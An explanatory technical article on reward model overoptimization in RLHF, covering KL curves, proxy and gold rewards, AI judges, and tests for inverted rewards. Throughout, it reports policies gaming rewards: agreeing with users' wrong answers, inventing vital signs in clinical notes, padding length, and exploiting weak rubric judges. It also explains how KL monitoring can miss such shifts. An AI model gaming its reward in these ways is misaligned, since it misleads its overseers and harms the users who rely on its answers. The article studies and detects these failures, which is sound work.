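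Quality still rises in this example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with normally distributed errors the gold gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, equal to quality's share of the variance in scores. Selection of this kind makes a run look better than it is, but it can't make quality fall. (Errors with heavy tails can behave much worse.)

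Quality can fall only if the policy reaches responses that the reward model systematically overrates. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it learns to reward length, even past the point where extra words help.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) measured a reward model's bias toward longer summaries. Labellers improved summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A bias of that size may do little harm among summaries of ordinary length, but it rewards the policy for writing longer ones.

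The overrated responses can also be rare at first. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model answer trivia questions after the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. The model agreed with the user on 3.1% of the questions. The team then told a judge to reward agreement, and calculated that perfectly optimising that judge's scores at a penalty weight of 0.25 would raise the error rate to 37.7%. Someone checking the judge on the model's ordinary answers would have had few chances to notice the problem, because 97% of those answers were correct.

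In their other experiment, they actually trained a small model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and an AI judge scored the notes for completeness. Before training, they revised the judge's instructions using eight ordinary notes that a stronger model had also rated. After 128 updates against the revised judge, the notes scored higher for completeness under the original instructions. However, the share with three or more invented vital signs had risen from 1.6% to 19.8%, and the stronger model's quality rating had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563.

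Invented vital signs were too rare in ordinary notes for the eight examples to expose the judge's weakness. When the team instead picked eight notes from a distribution close to the one that training against the judge would produce, the share of notes with invented vital signs ended at 1.0% and quality held steady. The quality ratings came from a language model, so physicians might have rated the notes differently.

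### The gold and proxy experiment

Collecting human judgements at every point of many training runs is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

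The team then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded both scores along the way. They used two methods, PPO (almost always without a KL penalty) and best-of-n sampling. In both, the gold reward first rose and later fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted these curves to the gold reward R:

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

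best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain since the start, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it. This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty weight of the same name.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several candidates. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, because it implies an infinite slope there.

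The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are less regular. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose the answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to choose from | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
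| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored a wrong answer above the right one once there were enough wrong answers to choose from. The gold model stands in for human judgment and also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole answer above the sponge answer.

Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference.

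A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The comparison covered only these two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

### Where the peak lies

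The slope of the curve for reinforcement learning is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is β × d*. Gao and colleagues published their fitted constants as plots without listing the numbers, so the values used here, α = 1.2 and β = 0.4, are only an illustration. They put the peak at d = 7.39, or 55 nats, with a gold gain of 2.96.

Gao and colleagues found the proxy score harder to fit, but at high KL it grew roughly linearly with d. The table uses an assumed slope of 1.2 for the proxy score.

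| KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.34 |
| 55 | 8.9 | 2.96 |
| 109 | 12.5 | 2.73 |
| 200 | 17.0 | 1.98 |
| 403 | 24.1 | 0.00 |

The proxy reward curve has no bend at 55 nats or anywhere else. Between 55 and 109 nats, the proxy reward rises by 41% while the gold reward falls by 8%. At 403 nats, the policy is no better than it was at the start of training, even though the logged proxy score is the highest of the run.

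The point where quality starts to fall is hard to detect even with a gold measure. Between 55 and 109 nats of KL divergence, the gold reward drops by only 0.22 points. If a point meant the same as it did on Anthropic's scale, people would prefer the earlier checkpoint's responses about 56% of the time. A team would need roughly 300 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split, and would have to choose the right two checkpoints to compare.

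The gold reward curve has the same shape around its peak for any α and β. At c times the peak's KL, the gold reward is √c × (1 − ½ log c) times its maximum. The gain is therefore 85% of its maximum at a quarter of the peak's KL, 92% at twice the peak's KL, and zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL.

Under this formula, stopping early loses little of the gold gain, but the loss from stopping late grows faster than you would expect from the KL values. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run whose gold score peaks at step 1,000 therefore has four times the peak's KL by step 2,000 and has lost 39% of its best gold gain. By about step 2,700 it has lost the entire gain.

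The position of the peak, however, depends heavily on the constants. With α still at 1.2, the peak is at 16 nats when β is 0.5 and at 403 nats when β is 0.3. A KL limit that worked for one reward model therefore may not suit another, even on the same task with the same policy.

For best-of-n, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls more steeply after that. Doubling the KL from its value at the peak removes 17% of the gain, and quadrupling it removes all of it. Few teams would get that far, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 6 to 12 nats means raising n from about 1,100 to about 440,000.

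Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because reinforcement learning took much more KL than best-of-n both to reach its peak gold score and to fall from it. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

### What a KL penalty changes

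A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable. Gao and colleagues tested this with several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at the same KL, but the gold reward at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so its effect on quality was much like that of ending the run early.

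They add that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. They don't know why PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update, which also slows the growth of KL, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did.

If the finding holds more widely, the proxy score gained per nat of KL is a poor way to choose between runs. A run with a KL penalty looks more efficient on that measure, but in these experiments the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score.

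The penalty's weight matters mainly because it determines where the policy stops. Training settles where the score gained per additional nat of KL equals that weight, so the curves in the table above imply that a weight of 0.08 stops the policy almost exactly at the peak of the gold gain. A weight of 0.2 stops it at 9 nats, with a gold gain of 2.28. TRL's default of 0.05 stops it at 144 nats, where the gold gain has fallen to 2.47.

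The penalised reward gives no warning in that last case. It rises from 6.1 at 55 nats to 7.2 at 144 nats because the proxy score is still growing faster than the penalty. An overoptimized run can therefore pass Hugging Face's test, just as an inverted run can. A team also can't calculate the right penalty weight in advance, because it depends on constants that the team can only get from a gold measure.

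### Results with people and held-out reward models

Gao and colleagues' gold reward was itself a model, but human judgements follow the same pattern. Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO against one reward model with different penalty weights. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people.

With light optimisation against the reward model, labellers liked the summaries better than before. With more optimisation, their preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

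The team published samples from a policy at a KL of 250 nats. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so if the samples kept to that limit, the KL was more than 5 nats per token. A typical token was then over 150 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy. Most engineers would notice a KL that high on a short-text task, but quality starts to decline earlier, at values that look less extreme.

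A measure can also lose accuracy simply because the policy has improved. ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the models before reinforcement learning. On summaries from the trained policy, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while the learned reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

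In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's team looked for overoptimization without collecting new labels. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against the first model and used the second only to score the policy's responses. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower than the first's. This happened at all seven policy sizes, and larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization than smaller ones.

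The method takes few resources and catches errors that come from quirks in one half of the data. The team points out that it misses errors that both halves produce. In a likely example, a reward model rated an honest "I don't know" far below an answer about US elections that was presented as the result of a web search and contained subtle mistakes. Researchers had written both answers by hand, but the reward model had been trained only on text from models. A second reward model trained on similar text could easily make the same mistake.

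Training can also over-optimise one part of a reward while under-optimising another. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team believes it had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. It scored a later run separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The harmlessness score had reached the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while the helpfulness score was still well within the usual range, a difference that an average of the two would have hidden.

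### Training without a reward model

If overoptimization comes from errors in a reward model, training without one might avoid it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on preference pairs. They raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of the reference policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with these methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven KL penalty weights, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference policy, their win rate rose and then fell. Models with a loose KL constraint often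 did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the methods, IPO.

Gao's formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the fit isn't evidence for the logarithmic form in particular. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs had any clear relation to the win rate, so these usual training statistics didn't help in spotting the decline.

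Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. A prompt has three possible responses. The data compare the first two twice, with opposite preference labels, and never include the third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so training can move probability to unjudged responses without increasing the loss.

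### How far the preference data can take a policy

This suggests that the amount of preference data should limit how far it is worth moving the policy. Gao and colleagues saw that more data helped but found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and no policy can gain more than

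σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the familiar square-root limit. The part with M says that the comparisons can only identify good responses among those they cover, and the best of a larger collection is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one.

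Adding comparisons therefore helps surprisingly little. A 500-fold increase raises the useful KL by log 500, or about 6 nats. KL beyond the useful amount can't improve quality further, although it can still raise the proxy score.

The formula sets a ceiling but doesn't by itself predict a fall. In the same model, an ideal proxy would give each response the average true reward that the data imply. A response unlike anything in the data would then get an average score, and the policy would gain nothing by moving toward it. Under such a proxy, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward, so overoptimization can't occur. Real reward models extrapolate, and they give very high scores to some responses unlike any in their training data. This is probably the main reason a gold curve turns down rather than leveling off.

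Aouad and colleagues tested the rule for data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each achieved. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root comes only from the experiments with larger proxies. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

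The team selected or reweighted 8,192 stored responses per prompt and did not train a policy. A pool of that size limits the KL to about 9 nats. Reinforcement learning usually goes well beyond that, so the rule is better evidence of how the best achievable quality depends on data than of the KL at which a PPO run should stop.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Many recent runs get their reward from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Judging small, readable questions might seem to leave less room for error than giving one overall score.

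Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any gap between the rewards came from the judge. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, the two rewards stayed close.

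Every 25 steps, the team also counted the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit but all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

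On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. These are shares of all criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. But most of the credit added by training was mistaken, as we would expect if training selects for responses that the judge wrongly credits.

The kinds of mistake the judge made hardly changed during training. In 36% of cases, it gave credit to a response that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35% it credited something the response hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The policy only needed to exploit these ordinary weaknesses. Someone reading the judge's verdicts on early responses would have found them, but couldn't have told how much they would matter later.

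Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed that quality fell. The policy with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316. The training reward was at or very near its highest value at the final checkpoint of every run, so choosing the weak-judge policy's checkpoint by reward would have given a worse medical model than the one from step 200. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to about the same extent.

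Other recent work measures the same gap. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy every 20 steps, on questions unlike those used in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge, which lets them identify when the policy begins to exploit those biases.

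A stronger judge doesn't correct for qualities the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the untrained model with the policy trained using the stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but strong judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model and rated the trained policy lower on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. The gains were mostly in completeness, because most criteria could be met by mentioning something, and longer responses with more claims mention more. A gold measure that used the same rubric as the training reward would have shown this run improving.

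## Does a low or steady KL mean that little has gone wrong?

A low or steady KL is fair evidence that the policy hasn't changed much overall, but weak evidence against a serious change in a small part of its behaviour. The curve averages over prompts, and often over tokens, so a large change in a few of them may barely affect it. If the reward gives a few responses extremely high scores, the mean score can rise without limit while KL shrinks towards zero. KL can also be high for harmless reasons.

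### How averaging hides a change

Suppose the reference policy goes along with a certain kind of dangerous request 1% of the time, and training raises this to 50%. If nothing else about the responses changes, the KL on those requests is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats

If one prompt in a thousand is a request of this kind, the mean KL rises by only 0.0016 nats. The table gives the same calculation for more extreme changes.

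| Frequency of the behaviour on the affected prompts | KL on those prompts | Rise in mean KL if they are 1 in 100 | Rise in mean KL if they are 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| from 1% to 100% | 4.61 | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| from one in a million to 100% | 13.82 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

Sampling noise is far larger than these amounts. In the normal-score model at a KL of 8 nats, the log ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of 4 nats. The mean over a batch of 512 responses therefore has a standard error of 0.18 nats, over a hundred times the 0.0016 in the first row. Reducing the standard error to 0.0016 nats would take about 6 million responses. With batches of 512, an affected prompt would also appear only once every two batches on average.

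The mean KL limits how large a hidden change can be, because KL can't be negative on any group of prompts, but the limit is too high to be useful. If the mean is 8 nats, the KL on one prompt in a thousand could be as high as 8,000 nats.

The choice of prompts matters just as much, because the KL curve covers only the prompts in the training batches and a policy can also change on others. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a reasoning model to respond more safely and then measured its KL from the base model at each token position. The KL stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but was very low on general prompts. This change was deliberate, but a KL chart for the general prompts alone would have shown almost none of it.

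A policy can also keep changing while its KL curve stays flat, even when no adaptive controller is holding KL steady. A flat curve means only that the policy stays equally far from the reference. In the toy example of film reviews, policy A (mostly praise) and policy B (mostly complaint) are both 0.25 nats from the reference. A policy could move from A to B while its KL stays at 0.25 nats, passing through a policy that outputs "long" about half the time.

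### Where KL concentrates within a response

Averaging over the tokens in a response dilutes a change in the same way. If one token in a 1,000-token response goes from a probability of 1% to 50%, the sequence KL is 1.61 nats and the per-token average is 0.0016 nats.

That one token can change everything after it without adding any more to the KL, because KL at each later position compares the two policies' predictions given the text so far. If the policy starts with "Sure" where the reference would have refused, and the reference would have continued from "Sure" in the same way, the remaining positions add nothing, even though the finished responses may share hardly a word with the old ones.

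In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this kind of concentration in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and computed the KL between each model's safety-trained chat version and its base version at every token position. The KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

Those first tokens strongly affected whether a response was harmful. The Llama chat model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the team made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without further training.

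Another model had written the harmful answers, so these KL values aren't quite what a training dashboard would plot. But Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and six updates raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. They measured KL from the original chat model on the fine-tuned model's own responses, and it was again markedly higher at the early tokens.

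In later models, KL can be concentrated elsewhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request and record a decision before responding. Its KL from the version without this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then gradually vanished. This suggests that KL is concentrated wherever training places the decision, which may not be at the start.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also changes few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with their trained versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats. Often more than 80% of positions, and in some cases more than 98%, had near-zero divergence, even without a KL penalty. Yet the trained models performed very differently from the base models.

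If 98% of positions contributed nothing to a per-token KL of 0.01 nats, the other 2% would average 0.5 nats each.

How far the changes spread depends on the training method. In the same study, DAPO with a looser limit on probability increases changed more positions than more conservative methods, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, changed many more. The same word could appear at a position with high divergence in one context and low divergence in another, so searching for a list of suspicious words would not find the changed positions.

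### High rewards at almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that rare behaviour can dominate a run's average score. The paper splits the score into true quality plus an error, and its result depends on how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a,

exp(a × x) × P(score > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as the score grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

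If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target and a smaller KL. If true quality is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference policy's level as KL goes to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without bound while the policy's responses are on average no better than the reference policy's.

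The proof builds such a policy directly. Shift the scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and choose a constant c.

1. Pick a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, and scale down all other responses to make room.
2. Each of the boosted responses scores more than t, so together they add more than (c/t) × t = c to the mean.
3. If the reference policy gave these responses a total probability of p, the KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p).
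4. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. As t rises, the KL goes to zero, but the contribution to the mean stays above c.

The mean score can be made as large as you like by choosing a large enough c. The result also applies to language models because generating text only appends tokens and the score depends only on the finished response. Next-token probabilities can therefore produce any reweighting of whole responses by their scores.

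The table shows this calculation for c = 10 and two kinds of tail. An ordinary response scores above t with probability 1/t³ in the power-law case and exp(−t) in the exponential case. The mean score rises by about 15 points in every power-law row and by about 10 in every exponential row.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after boosting | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
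| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

In the last row, 999 out of 1,000 responses are ordinary, and the power-law policy still has a mean score 15 points higher at a KL of 0.02 nats. With the exponential tail, choosing more extreme responses does not reduce the KL in this way.

Light tails can also give a good outcome. If quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then in theory the best policy's true quality grows without limit as beta approaches zero. The paper reaches similar conclusions for another kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses above a score threshold, so the problem isn't limited to KL.

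### How likely this is in practice

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the last row of the table, the reference policy produces a response above the threshold once in a trillion attempts. A run with 2 million responses, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, would almost certainly not produce one at the start. Training could still reach such a policy gradually if moderately overrated responses led to more extreme ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes growth in both score and KL as more likely under an ordinary penalty, in which case true quality might rise too.

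The team also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to classify, but they were compatible with a light tail.

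Random samples give little information about the most extreme scores, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points at a KL of 13.35 nats. If scores were normally distributed, a policy could gain at most 5.2 standard deviations at that KL, so this exploit would add very little reward for so large a divergence.

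These results make the catastrophe look unlikely for those two reward models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. A reward model that accepts only texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so strictly speaking its scores can't be heavy-tailed. The practical danger is a reward that behaves like a heavy-tailed one over the range a policy can reach.

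A bounded reward removes this danger. When a checker gives only 0 or 1, no response can score 10,000, so the theorem doesn't apply to much of the current training on mathematics and code. But clipping other rewards to a fixed range can hide important differences. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

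Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because a real reward model's errors probably depend on response quality. The paper gives an example in which the reward model makes errors only on middling responses, and those errors are normally distributed with mean zero. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting more strictly by score never yields excellent ones. The paper suggests that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold rewards fall even if their reward models had light tails.

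Where the tail is heavy, holding KL at a target may not help. Suppose a policy exploits the power-law reward in 1% of its responses. Moving from exploits worth about 100 points to ones worth about a million adds only 0.28 nats of KL. The policy can stay at its KL target by undoing 0.28 nats of changes that had improved its other responses. The KL curve then stays flat and the score climbs while quality falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes this outcome as likely under a KL cap, based on a similar toy model, but reports no training run in which it happened.

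### The evidence behind a common criticism of KL monitoring

In their survey of how models exploit faulty rewards, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that tracking KL is not enough to detect misalignment during training. They say that a policy can exploit a "low-probability spurious feature", such as a sycophantic tone, with a "minimal footprint" on the overall KL penalty. Their table of detection methods lists KL tracking as needing little compute and suited to global shifts in the policy's behaviour.

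The survey cites no source for the claim about a minimal footprint. Its preceding sentence cites Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues for the statement that severe overoptimization occurs even under strict KL constraints. Both papers support the view that a KL penalty doesn't prevent overoptimization, but neither measures how much a sycophantic tone or any other single feature adds to the KL.

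The arithmetic supports the claim only in part. If the reference policy already uses a tone in 5% of responses, using it every time adds 3 nats of KL per response. That increase would be easy to miss in a chat run at 50 nats, but obvious in one that normally stays at 0.2. For a feature that the reference uses only once in a million responses, the increase is 13.8 nats, which is not minimal. A rare feature has a small effect on the KL curve only if the policy uses it on few prompts or in few of its responses, or if the responses are long and the chart divides KL by their length.

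### A large KL can be harmless

KL also counts changes that don't matter. Suppose a response contains 20 places where the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two equally good wordings, such as "for example" and "for instance". If the trained policy always picks the same one, the KL is 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats. Going from refusing a dangerous request 99% of the time to refusing it half the time gives a KL of 1.61 nats, less than an eighth as much.

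A new answer format or a consistent house style has the same effect, and training often introduces these on purpose. A KL limit strict enough to catch harmful changes would therefore stop many good runs, and a harmful change could still fall within the limit if the policy's style stayed the same.

*EOPSA* (2026) gives an idea of how much divergence comes from style. It compared a student model with the teacher whose token probabilities the student was meant to learn, and categorized the tokens where the two differed most. Categories the paper treats as stylistic noise, including function words, made up 71.0% of these tokens. Safety-critical categories made up the other 29.0% but accounted for 48.3% of the KL. The average safety-critical token therefore had about 2.3 times the KL of the average stylistic one, but style accounted for slightly over half of the total.

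These figures come from training a student to imitate a teacher, and reinforcement learning may divide its KL differently. Stylistic changes may also sometimes be harmful. When the student learned from every token instead of a filtered selection, its reasoning became markedly worse, and *EOPSA* attributes this to stylistic changes.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The best evidence for watching KL concerns forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. GRPO used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming.

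The models trained with GRPO improved at the new task while their benchmark results barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but lowered benchmark results much more. KL from the original model, measured only on the new task's prompts, predicted this forgetting for both methods. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The team got a closer fit in a toy experiment, where they could train hundreds of small networks to completion. Each network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The team then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained at most 58%.

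To test whether KL, rather than the training method, explained the forgetting, the researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the KL deliberately and forgetting changed with it.

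Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the original because the model learns from its own responses instead of imitating text from elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this training ends at the policy with the smallest KL from the original among all policies that always succeed.

The KL that predicts forgetting best swaps the two models in the formula used on most dashboards, so it weights responses by their probability under the original model. If the original model uses a certain method in 20% of its answers, that method still gets 20% of the weight after training makes it rare.

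| Frequency of the method after training | Dashboard KL | Swapped KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22 nats | 1.34 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.22 nats | 2.26 nats |

The dashboard KL barely changes as the method disappears, while the swapped KL keeps growing. This may be why the swapped KL tracks lost abilities better. The difference was small in the toy experiment, though, where the dashboard KL still explained 93% of the variation.

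In his textbook, Lambert calls this result a powerful instrument for estimating forgetting and quotes the 96% figure. The relevant figure for language models is 71%, and other evidence is weaker still. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the relationship across several models, methods and datasets, estimating KL from 100 examples each time. GRPO again had lower KL and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But the overall correlation was only 0.52, which means KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting.

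Much of KL's power to predict forgetting may also come from the contrast between the two methods. Models trained with GRPO moved much less than the supervised ones, so the fit is weaker evidence about which of two GRPO runs will forget more. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger KL disrupts older abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

Even if KL predicted forgetting perfectly, it wouldn't show whether the new behaviour is good, because training on a correct reward and training on an inverted one can produce the same KL.

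## What should be checked when the curves look sound?

When both curves look sound, engineers should test the reward on pairs of responses where they already know which is better. A few dozen pairs are enough to expose an inverted reward, which can leave both curves looking normal. Engineers should also judge the policy's outputs with a measure of quality that training doesn't optimise. This can reveal overoptimisation, unless the measure shares the reward's errors.

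### The sign test

The sign test uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one plainly better than the other. Someone should write or choose the pairs by hand, because pairs taken from the preference data would carry over any labelling errors. The engineer then sends both responses through the same code the run will use, including the prompt template, the scorer and all weighting and normalisation. The number the optimiser receives should be higher for the better response. A test script that calls the reward model directly would miss a sign flip elsewhere in the training code.

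A working reward that ranks 95% of obvious pairs correctly should get about 19 of 20 right, while an inverted reward would get about one. The check also works with harder pairs, since a reward model that matches human preferences on 70% of ordinary pairs would get 25 or fewer out of 50 right only about 0.2% of the time.

A wrong sign in the loss comes after that point, so it needs a different test. The engineer can run one update on a batch that contains the good and bad responses, then compare their probabilities before and after. Over several prompts, the good responses should become more likely relative to the bad ones. Either test would probably have caught the 2019 bug before the team left the run going overnight.

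Neither test is good at finding a reward that is wrong on only one class of prompts. If that class makes up 5% of the data, 20 random pairs have a 36% chance of including none of it, and a single wrong ranking is easy to dismiss. Checking ten pairs from each dataset, language and task would make the fault obvious, because the reward would rank nearly all the pairs from the faulty class in the wrong order.

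*MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing AI judges, automates a similar test. It alters a response or its presentation and checks whether the judge's score changes as it should. The score should fall when a change makes the response worse, but stay the same after changes such as reordering the rubric. The tool verifies each change before using it, and reports every case where the judge failed to lower the score of a worsened response. In an example audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 250 questions, it proposed five kinds of change that should move the score and nine that shouldn't. The tool finds more of a judge's weaknesses than a handful of pairs would, but it can find errors in the training code only if the altered responses also go through that code.

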